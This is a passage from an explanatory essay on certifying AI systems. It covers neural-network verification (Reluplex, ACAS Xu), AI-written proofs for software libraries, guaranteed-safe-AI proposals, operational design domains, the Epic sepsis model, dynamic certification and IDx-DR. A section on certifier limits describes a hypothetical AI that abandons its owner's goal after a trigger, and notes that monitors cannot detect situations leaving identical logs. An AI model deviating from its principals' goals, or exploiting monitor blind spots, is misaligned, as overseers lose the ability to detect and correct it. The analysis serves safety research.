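| Distance to the intruder, ρ | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet | About 460 to 550 metres |
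| Direction of the intruder, θ | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians | Within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
| Intruder's relative heading, ψ | ψ ≥ 3.10 radians | Flying almost directly towards us |
| Own speed | ≥ 980 feet per second | At least 1,075 km/h |
| Intruder's speed | ≥ 960 feet per second | At least 1,053 km/h |

The network gives each piece of advice a score *s*, and the lowest score wins. For every input in the table, the property therefore requires

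$$s_{\text{clear}} > \min(s_{\text{weak left}},\ s_{\text{weak right}},\ s_{\text{strong left}},\ s_{\text{strong right}})$$

Each network has 300 nodes in six layers, and about 13,000 parameters. A node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we knew which case applied at each node, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method could solve them. But with two possible cases per node, 300 nodes have 2^300 combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

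The solver, also called Reluplex, avoids trying most of them. It searches for a counterexample, here a permitted input for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score.

1. Write the network, the input ranges and the forbidden output as equations and inequalities.
2. Find numbers that satisfy the linear part, and let some nodes break the ReLU rule for the moment.
3. Repair the broken nodes. A repair can push other numbers out of range, so keep going.
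4. If the same node has needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases, one for each state of the node.
5. Meanwhile, narrow the range of values each node can take. If a node's sum can no longer change sign, drop the other case.
6. Stop on finding a real counterexample, or when every case has led to a contradiction. In the second event no counterexample exists, and the property holds.

The solver could often settle all the other nodes after splitting on about a tenth of them. It proved the head-on property for all 42 networks that the property applied to, in just under eight hours total. Larger regions were harder to check. A claim about distant intruders took 50 hours for a single network, and the solver ran out of time on another claim that covered intruders at every distance and angle in the network's range. The solver also found an input for which one network's advice disagreed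 with the original table, a real fault that the researchers expected retraining to fix.

A network could satisfy the head-on property and still warn far too late. At those speeds, two aircraft at the same height would meet in less than a second, and in that time even the strongest turn would move ours only about seven metres sideways. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the network's advice avoids collisions. They also used rounded arithmetic to save time. They monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a sound result.

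### Larger networks

For networks that classify pictures, researchers usually prove local robustness. They take one picture *x* and show that every picture *x′* close to it gets the same label:

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

A proof can show that changing each pixel in an image of a pedestrian by up to δ won't make the network classify the pedestrian as a lamp post. The proof covers every change within that limit, including one that an attacker has chosen, while RoMA estimates how often random noise would cause the error. Proofs can take much longer as δ increases. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

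Newer tools handle much larger networks, mainly because they calculate upper and lower bounds for each layer before they split any cases. By 2025 α,β-CROWN, which has won several of the field's annual contests, could prove local robustness for some image networks with millions of parameters. Sometimes the bounds are too loose to settle the question, and the tool has to split cases or stop without an answer.

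That is a large improvement on 13,000 parameters, but the largest generative models have up to trillions. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) write that our ability to guarantee the behaviour of such models remains limited. They prefer to attach a controller that monitors and corrects a model while it runs. Even *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for image networks published nine years after the original solver, still cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique could work for real-world networks.

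Besides size, another obstacle is defining what to prove. Local robustness covers only pictures close to a given one, so it gives no information about a pedestrian who looks quite different. We'd like to prove that the detector finds the pedestrian in every picture that contains one, but nobody has a formula for "pedestrian" to put into the proof. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because each network's inputs are five numbers with physical units.

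### Security proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster. They used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

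The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs, a practice known as fuzzing. The team turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical properties, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the bounds:

- **Property:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code).
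- **Code:** 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data to a library. This is less than everything the libraries can do.
- **Inputs:** anything under 64 megabytes.
- **Machine:** a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux.

The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. A fuzzer could never try more than a tiny fraction of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

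Relying on Claude's proofs doesn't require trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense along the way. The checker is important because people are unlikely to read the proofs, which run to about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

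A proof that a library never crashes doesn't show that it does its job, because a program that ignored its input and exited immediately would never crash either. To prove that it does, somebody has to state what the job is. Claude did this stronger kind of proof for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library that has a published specification to check it against.

Code is easier to verify than a neural network partly because programmers divide it into functions with separate jobs. A prover can establish a fact about one function and reuse it wherever the program calls that function. The nodes of a network don't have separate jobs in this way, which is also why aviation engineers can't trace its parameters to requirements. Claude is also a large neural network, and nobody has published a comparable proof about it.

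### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would extend proofs from programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex, is among them. Their proposal has three components, which might look like this for the braking system:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It would include the grip of a wet road and how fast people step off a kerb.
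- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example a maximum probability of hitting a pedestrian.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The proof can concern a probability, so it doesn't have to rule out every accident.

Unlike the specifications in the ACAS Xu proofs, one about collisions would have exposed a network that warned too late, because the world model would include how quickly the aircraft can turn.

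Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the physical world is too complicated to model well enough to prove how an AI system will behave in it. At best, he argued, we could get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. A proof also needs accurate data about the starting conditions, and nobody can measure everything that matters about a street, let alone a human body.

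The proposal already allows for some of this, since its world models can include uncertainty about how the world works. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to critics in 2025 that engineers rely on imperfect models all the time, and that a model can be deliberately pessimistic. For example, if nobody knows how slippery a road is, the proof can assume that it is icy.

Pessimistic assumptions work well for quantities like friction, where we know which direction is worse. This kind of guarantee seems realistic for a robot arm in a cage, or for parts of a power grid, where engineers already have good equations. The braking system is much harder, because its world model would have to describe how a child in a raincoat looks through a wet lens at dusk. The only obvious worst case is that the camera detects nothing, and no braking system would pass under that assumption. Dickson's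 objection therefore seems too strong as a general rule, though it seems right about streets.

The British research agency ARIA has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Of the three components, the verifier has benefited most from recent progress, because AI can now write very long proofs. The other two are less developed, and nobody has published a guarantee of this kind for an AI system that drives on ordinary streets.

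### A certifier for every system is impossible

In *The Ineliminable Anchor* (October 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues consider a certifier that reads the complete description of an AI system and answers whether the system will keep to its goal for ever. They prove that if the class of systems is broad enough, no algorithm can always finish and always answer correctly.

Their proof uses the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Now take any program *P* with an input *x*, and build the following AI system:

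1. It starts in mode 0, in which it does what its owner wants.
2. At each step, it also simulates one more step of *P* running on *x*.
3. If *P* stops, the system switches permanently to mode 1 and does something else.

For any program *P*, it is possible to build a system that keeps to its goal forever if and only if *P* never stops. A perfect certifier could solve the halting problem by examining such systems, which is impossible, so no perfect certifier exists. Combining several certifiers wouldn't help, because the combination would be a larger program.

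The result is closely related to Rice's theorem (1953), and software engineers have always worked within such limits. The result rules out a certifier that always answers, is always right, and accepts every system in the class. As Li and colleagues point out, it doesn't apply to procedures that aren't required to do all three.

A certifier that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it does give a verdict, and a regulator can refuse a certificate when the answer is "don't know". Some safe systems would then go without a certificate, which is unfair to their makers but doesn't endanger anyone on the road.

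The certifier could also accept only a restricted class of systems. A pedestrian detector with fixed parameters does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each picture, so its computation always ends. With exact arithmetic, Reluplex would always reach the right answer about an ACAS Xu network, although it might take a very long time. Limiting the period also helps. The certifier can find out whether the system above keeps to its goal for a million steps by running it for a million steps.

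The halting problem applies to computer programs in general, but the team on Anthropic's project restricted the inputs and memory and obtained 239 proofs. The team also published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, which amounts to answering "don't know".

### Checking what the proof assumes

Another result from Li and colleagues is simpler and probably matters more for certificates. If two situations leave exactly the same record inside a system, no monitor that reads only that record can tell them apart. Their example is a coding agent whose goal is to update one service, which it reaches through an alias. If the alias points to a different service, and the agent receives the same replies as the intended service would give, the mistake can't be detected from the agent's logs.

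A life-size photograph of a person on the back of a lorry could produce the same pixels in a car's camera as a real person. Any proof about the detector would then apply equally to both, so it couldn't establish which one is on the road. That information has to come from another sensor, or from an assumption in the world model about how often lorries carry such photographs.

A proof's assumptions can also be long. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. A program checks all of the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, but it has to take as given about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. A mistake in those lines, which would fill more than 500 pages at 50 lines to a page, could leave the proof valid but irrelevant.

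Engineers can remove some assumptions. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof about the machine code that a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. The proof still needs a model of the processor. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and models and choosing assumptions. They work for a verification company and so have an interest in this work being difficult, but the Signal figures support their claim.

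A certificate that read only "formally verified" would be about as vague as one that read "acceptably safe". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use the phrase to mean many different things, and that formally verified systems can still have bugs. The certificate would have to state the property that was proved and list the proof's assumptions, and the certifier would have to check whether those assumptions hold where the system is actually used.

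A proof could be good evidence about every part of the braking system after the detector. Engineers might prove that if the detector reports a person in the car's path in three successive pictures, the controller requests full braking within a tenth of a second. They can state that claim exactly, and the code is probably short. They still have to count how often the detector misses a person, using pictures that resemble the street closely enough.

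## What can be certified when the conditions of use are partly unknown?

To judge whether test pictures resemble the streets where a car will be used, we have to know what those streets are like. The example certificate for the braking system specifies the speed, the lighting, the weather and the pedestrians, but leaves out almost everything else about a street. Most of what it leaves out, such as the colour of the houses, hardly matters, but some of it could cause the car to hit somebody.

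### Untested, unlisted and changed conditions

Tests can leave out conditions that are familiar to everyone. Road workers, for example, wear reflective strips so that drivers notice them at night. In tests reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road, under three levels of road lighting. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 didn't slow down at all. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, so the problem can be solved. The Honda had an "advanced" rating for night-time performance, but the dummy in the institute's standard test wears a black shirt and blue trousers. A certificate based on that test would correctly describe how the car responds to the standard dummy, but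 it would be of little use to a road worker.

Pedestrian-detection systems are improving quickly. In tests by AAA, an American motoring organisation, night-time avoidance of pedestrians rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. But AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Other conditions are missing because nobody thought of them. Two removal men might carry a large mirror across the road at dusk, so that an approaching car's camera records the car's own headlights above two pairs of legs. A certificate for "adults on foot" covers these men, even if no tester imagined the case. Omissions can also be much more ordinary, as with the Uber car in Tempe, which was not designed to allow for pedestrians outside crossings.

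A complete list of conditions can also go out of date. A town might replace its orange street lights with white ones, or electric scooters might become popular. The braking system can also change how drivers behave. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and an attentive driver brakes in time for nine out of ten of those. The car then hits one pedestrian in 10,000. If drivers come to rely on the system and catch only half of its misses, the car hits one in 2,000, which is five times as many, although the detector's miss rate still matches the certificate.

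More tests will deal with the reflective strips, but they will deal with the mirror only if somebody looks for things like it. Work done before approval cannot reveal how drivers will behave two years later.

### The operational design domain

The standard way to limit this ignorance is to state the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes the usual definition of an operational design domain, from the engineering standard SAE J3016: the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A good description also covers combinations of conditions, because a car may cope with 50 km/h and with a wet road separately, but not with 50 km/h on a wet downhill road.

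The main benefit is that the maker can exclude conditions it doesn't understand. Nobody needs to know how the detector performs in fog if the certificate excludes fog and the car warns the driver when there is fog. But if the car can't detect fog, the exclusion mostly determines who pays for any resulting accident.

Ryan and McDermid's deeper worry is that people write these descriptions in human terms. We expect fog and rain to be difficult because they are difficult for us, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers and may fail under quite different conditions. In their example, an image-recognition model labelled street art on the side of a building as a bus. The reflective strips are a better example, because people add them to make a person easier to see. Ryan and McDermid would rather probe the trained model to find where it fails, then design safeguards for those failures. They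 admit that they don't know how feasible this is. The probing would also have to be repeated after each retraining, since a new model may fail in different places even if the written domain stays the same.

### ISO 21448 and cars that work as designed

The Honda that didn't respond to the reflective strips wasn't broken. Car makers have long had a standard for faults, ISO 26262, but it is based on the assumption that a system is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the specification has a gap or the system doesn't perform well enough. Engineers call this subject SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". ISO's draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), allows for specification gaps that are "known or unknown at a given point in the system lifecycle".

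The standard sorts driving scenarios into four numbered areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) summarises them. The braking examples here are illustrative.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a worker in reflective strips at night. Improve the system or restrict its use, then test again. | Area 3: the men with the mirror, before anyone thinks of them. Search for such cases and estimate how much risk remains. |
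| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: an adult in plain clothes at noon. Show by testing that the scenario belongs here. | Area 4: an odd scene that the car would handle well. It needs no repair. |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a scenario moves between areas. Software generates layouts and runs them in a simulator. If the vehicle breaks a safety limit, the discovery moves that layout from area 3 to area 2. Engineers then find a remedy and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which moves it to area 1. However, the software builds its layouts from concepts such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages, so it is probably better at finding untested combinations of familiar things than at coming up with a case like the mirror.

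For what remains in area 3, the standard recommends exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the calculation for false braking in the standard's annex. Engineers first set an acceptable rate based on human drivers, requiring that the system brake without cause no more often than people cause rear-end collisions. They then apply the same formula as for counting trials, with distance in place of the number of trials.

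If people cause one such collision per million kilometres (an invented figure), 95% confidence requires about 3 million kilometres without false braking. If the car brakes falsely before then, it fails. The maker can't keep driving until the average improves, because that would give a bad system more chances to pass by luck.

The test drive can legitimately be shortened. Most false brakings do no harm because nobody is close behind. If another car follows closely in one case out of ten, and its driver fails to stop in a tenth of those cases, the system can brake falsely 100 times as often for the same number of collisions, which reduces the drive to 30,000 kilometres. But this figure depends on both fractions being right, and they may differ from one country to another. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten approaches to reducing the distance, found substantial shortcomings or missing steps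 in all of them, and concluded that nothing can fully replace road testing.

Unlike a list of scenarios, road testing on representative routes can put an upper bound on the total rate of failures from all causes, including those nobody has thought of. The bound applies only to the total, and the test may miss rare conditions entirely. A condition that occurs on average once in 10 million kilometres has a 74% chance of never appearing in a drive of 3 million. The bound also holds only for the roads as they were during the test.

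### Drawing the limits from data

Engineers could work out the operating conditions from records of past operation instead of asking experts to write them down. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this developed at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The method treats each record as a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as speed and altitude.

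1. Sort the records into conditions that belong inside the domain and conditions that don't. Set some of the inside records aside.
2. Merge near-duplicates, so that a thousand identical flights don't count a thousand times.
3. Give each remaining inside point a bell-shaped score that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The bell is wide where points are close together and narrow where a point is isolated.
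4. For any new condition *x*, combine the scores α₁, α₂ and so on from all the points:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

5. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, shrink the bells that contribute most until it doesn't.
6. Choose a cut-off so that no more than a set share of ordinary inside conditions, such as 10%, should fall below it. The records set aside in step 1 serve to calibrate it.

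A condition that gets 0.6 from one nearby point and 0.5 from another has a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The researchers tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries, including rings and banana shapes. They then applied it to the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But at the 10% cut-off it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, mainly because the recorded aircraft had never been in the conditions it rejected. Rejecting valid conditions is a fairly good kind of error for a safety limit, though it would prevent an operator from using the system in many conditions where it is valid.

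The method also handles holes in the domain. A simpler approach, the convex hull, draws the tightest surface without inward dents around all the data, so it encloses any holes. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points from a region that the researchers had excluded. The more complex method accepted 4%, and about half a per cent once the researchers had supplied examples from that region.

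Christensen and colleagues state that the result shows where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. The domain includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records unless somebody labels them, and it excludes valid conditions that never appeared. The researchers also didn't test what happens when conditions shift after development or when some labels are wrong. If the braking system's records include speed, rain and brightness but not clothing, a worker in reflective strips looks the same in the data as any other pedestrian on a dry night. The method can reveal gaps only along the dimensions somebody chose to measure, so it still depends on a list of those dimensions.

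### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals provide unusually good evidence on how a system performs when organizations other than its developer use it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

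Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool in 2021. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. Guessing gives 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers measured 63%.

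Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it flagged just 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model had learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Much of the gap in performance therefore came from what the model was built to predict, rather than from where it was used. Hospitals also differ, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside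 tests with AUCs from 47% to 83%, but some of that spread may come from differing definitions.

A later study separates the two causes better. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and used one definition of sepsis throughout.

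| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but the score needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37. A national certificate that fixed the alert level at 37 would therefore have left Michigan catching fewer cases than Emory. The model also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no count, so the researchers had to exclude them. The number of patients the model can help therefore depends partly on how quickly a hospital's laboratory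 works. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version as of August 2025.

The alerts may also make the model look better than it is. The study's definition of sepsis relies partly on orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

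A successful model can seem less accurate than it is, because treatment prevents some of the illnesses it predicts. If 25 of 100 flagged patients would have become seriously ill, and early treatment prevents this in 15 of them, only 10 alerts will seem correct. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as the model improves outcomes. Hospitals could measure the true accuracy by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, but those patients might then go without treatment they need. Van Calster and colleagues conclude in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually not stated.

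### Dynamic certification

If a certificate will expire anyway, the certifier could plan for that from the beginning. Software certifiers have faced a milder version of this problem. *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) describes how applications began to call on different online services each time they ran, so certifiers had to check them again during operation.

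Dynamic certification extends this idea to autonomous machines. The certifier approves a list of uses, each paired with a context, such as braking for pedestrians on town streets by day, and revises the list as evidence comes in. The developer first describes the system's parts, the contexts it should work in, what counts as success in each, and the variations it should tolerate. All of these can change during three stages of testing.

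- **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or on a computer. Developers check that the parts work together and build a mathematical model of the system in its surroundings.
- **Transitional testing** moves into the real world under close control, for example in an industrial park with little traffic. Testers deliberately look for difficult situations to find out where the system stops working.
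- **Confirmatory testing** puts the system into ordinary use, but only for the approved pairs. Monitoring is heavy at first. It checks reliability and also whether the system's idea of success matches what its users want.

A system can go back a stage at any time, so approval can narrow as well as widen.

The proposal's main example is a drone that delivers parcels in the same area as a delivery robot on the ground. The drone must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and the danger is that it lands on the robot. The designers divide the area into a grid and use a parametric Markov decision process, a model in which the drone chooses each move, chance affects the result, and some of the probabilities are left open. Here *p*₁ is the chance of losing the connection at each step and *p*₂ the chance of regaining it. The requirement is that the drone must not crash before it reaches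 its goal:

$$\neg\,\text{Crash}\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \text{Goal}$$

At first the designers know little about the connection and assume that *p*₁ equals *p*₂. A computer then works out the best flying strategy, which succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If real-world trials show that the two probabilities differ, the designers return to the early phase and recalculate with both.

The designers might conclude that the drone is safe enough wherever *p*₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb may meet that condition while a city centre doesn't, and the city would then need more signal towers or the drone a better radio. In a city with flat roofs, the drone can wait on a roof and cross only when it is safe, so it avoids a crash whatever the two probabilities are. But it may wait for a long time, so the designers then have to add its battery to the model.

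The example is attractive because the certifier learns which facts about a place matter and can measure them before approving the next place. But the model contains only what somebody put into it. It omits the danger of a child running up to a drone that has just landed, so the certifier would not discover that danger until a trial or later.

For the braking system, approval could start with daylight and extend to lit streets at night. After a result like the one with the reflective strips, the certifier could withdraw approval for roadworks until the maker had fixed the detector. Such limits would be easy to enforce for a taxi fleet, whose operator can keep its cars out of certain streets, but much harder for privately owned cars. This approach would also take a lot of work for a general-purpose model, whose users keep finding new uses.

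### Who bears the risk while the certifier learns?

Dynamic certification lets a system into public places before anyone fully knows where it fails. Elaine Herzberg was killed by a self-driving car during testing on public roads, with a person in the driving seat who was supposed to intervene. Ryan and McDermid note that this person was distracted and that the software gave no warning. Close oversight, one of the main safeguards in transitional testing, failed in this case.

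Supporters of dynamic certification compare it with drug approval, in which a medicine is given to a few people under careful supervision before it reaches the public. They accept that the procedures don't transfer directly, but see them as proof that approval in stages can work. The comparison is weakest on consent. People in a drug trial have agreed to take part and may benefit from the drug, whereas a pedestrian near a self-driving car hasn't agreed to be part of a test and may not know that one is going on. The benefits of that test go largely to the car's owner and maker. Another difference is that drug trials usually have a comparison group, which helps researchers tell whether the drug caused a harm.

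A traditional certificate leaves the unknown conditions in place and exposes the public to them all at once, often with nobody recording how often they occur. Waiting to certify a system also delays its benefits. According to IIHS, automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, although it makes almost no difference on dark roads.

Much therefore depends on the size of the first fleet. If an unlisted fault injures one person per million kilometres and each car drives 15,000 kilometres a year, a fleet of 100 cars would cause its first injury after about eight months on average. A fleet of 100,000 would cause about four a day, so more than a hundred people would be injured if the regulator took a month to act. Staged approval seems easier to defend than full release if the certifier limits the number of cars, decides beforehand what would end the trial, and makes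 the operator compensate anyone the cars injure. It is also easier to defend for a braking assistant, where a driver can still brake, than for a driverless car.

Dynamic certification fails if systems aren't monitored after release. A regulator that adopted it without funding the monitoring would only make early approval easier. Medicine has a poor record of such monitoring. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the FDA came with plans for surveillance after release. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most AI tools in clinical use are never systematically re-evaluated.

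### Monitors that run with the system

A run-time monitor can do some of the watching automatically. It checks each input while the system is working and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar or the model's output seems uncertain. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes a certification scheme with two parts, safer design and this kind of error detection.

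It is hard to decide when a monitor should raise an alarm. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs often get overlapping scores, so a strict threshold causes constant false alarms, while a lenient one lets unfamiliar inputs through. New combinations of familiar features are also difficult. A detector may have learned from pictures of reflective strips by day and of plain clothes at night, but never of strips at night. Valentin asks whether a monitor should reject such a combination even if the model handles it well, and proposes withholding some combinations from training to test how well the model handles them.

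The DLR method can also serve as a monitor. Its score falls gradually as conditions become less familiar, so engineers can set a warning level before the final limit. But the 10% cut-off from the aviation test would reject about one in ten ordinary conditions, which few drivers would accept. Christensen and colleagues avoided neural networks for monitoring because a learned monitor would need its own training, assurance and operating domain.

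A monitor can't detect what the sensors don't record, and a detector may classify a person in reflective strips as not a person with high confidence. An alarm is useful only if the system can then respond safely. The drone can wait on a roof, but a car that meets an unfamiliar shape at 50 km/h has to brake or carry on. For emergency braking, monitors are probably most useful for slower changes, such as a dirty lens or gathering fog, when there is time to tell the driver that the system is off.

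### Showing that a new place is equivalent

Aviation has a strict rule for reusing an approval in a new environment. DO-330, a companion to the software standard DO-178C, covers the tools that engineers use to develop and check aircraft software. According to Zietsman, a tool's earlier qualification carries over if the tool, its requirements and its environment are all the same. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent and that the requirements still apply. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant works out which parts of the earlier approval the change affects and qualifies those again.

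The rule's important feature is that approval lapses unless the applicant can show equivalence. Zietsman applies the rule by analogy to the written instructions that govern AI systems, but it would suit the systems themselves at least as well. A maker that had tested its braking system in Lyon would need to show that conditions in Oslo in December were similar enough, and would probably have to run new tests in the dark. A hospital that wanted to rely on Emory's results for the sepsis model would first need to compare its patients with Emory's. Given how much the four health systems differed, it would often have to do its own validation.

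Proving equivalence is harder for a detector than for a software tool, because someone has to know which differences matter. Until that is known, a certifier can at least compare conditions that have caused problems before, such as lighting, clothing and road layout, and run a smaller set of tests in the new place.

The rule also works best when somebody decides to move the system. A company knows when it starts selling cars in Norway, but nobody submits an application when scooters become popular or drivers stop paying attention. Those changes need a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone's decision. The end-of-validity row on the braking certificate already covers retraining and a new camera. It could also cover a new country and a measured rise in collisions or false brakings above a stated level. The maker would then have to collect those figures from cars it had already sold.

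## How has certification against stated goals worked for medical AI?

Medicine has more experience of certifying AI against stated goals than any other field. The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and has since authorised more than 1,500. A few had to meet numerical targets in a trial, but the FDA authorised most of them based on a comparison with an older product.

### IDx-DR: a goal set before the trial

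Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. More than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye exams. IDx-DR is software that is used to determine, from photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office, whether a patient should see a specialist. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

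The evidence came from a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. The trial report and the FDA's summary of its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, together contain nearly everything a certificate needs.

| Part | IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| Objective | Detect more than mild retinopathy, including swelling at the centre of the retina |
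| Measure | Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease whom it flags) and specificity (share of patients without it whom it clears) |
| Threshold | Targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity |
| Context of use | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy; one model of camera, the Topcon NW400 |
| Evidence | 900 patients at ten primary-care practices |
| End of validity | No date, but changes above a stated level require a new submission |

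Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then photographed a much larger area of each retina and scanned its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs by majority vote. Their grades and the scans formed the reference standard. Neither the photographers nor the readers knew the software's results. A separate company locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to it until the data were final.

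819 patients had both a grade and a result from the software. It flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. Partway through, the trial had begun recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, to find enough cases. After adjusting for this, the statisticians reported a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8–91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3–92.7%).

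Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints", and the estimates for sensitivity and specificity are both above their targets. But the statistical test used lower thresholds than the targets, requiring the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The lower bound for specificity is above both its threshold and its target, while the lower bound for sensitivity, 81.8%, is above the 75% threshold but below the 85% target.

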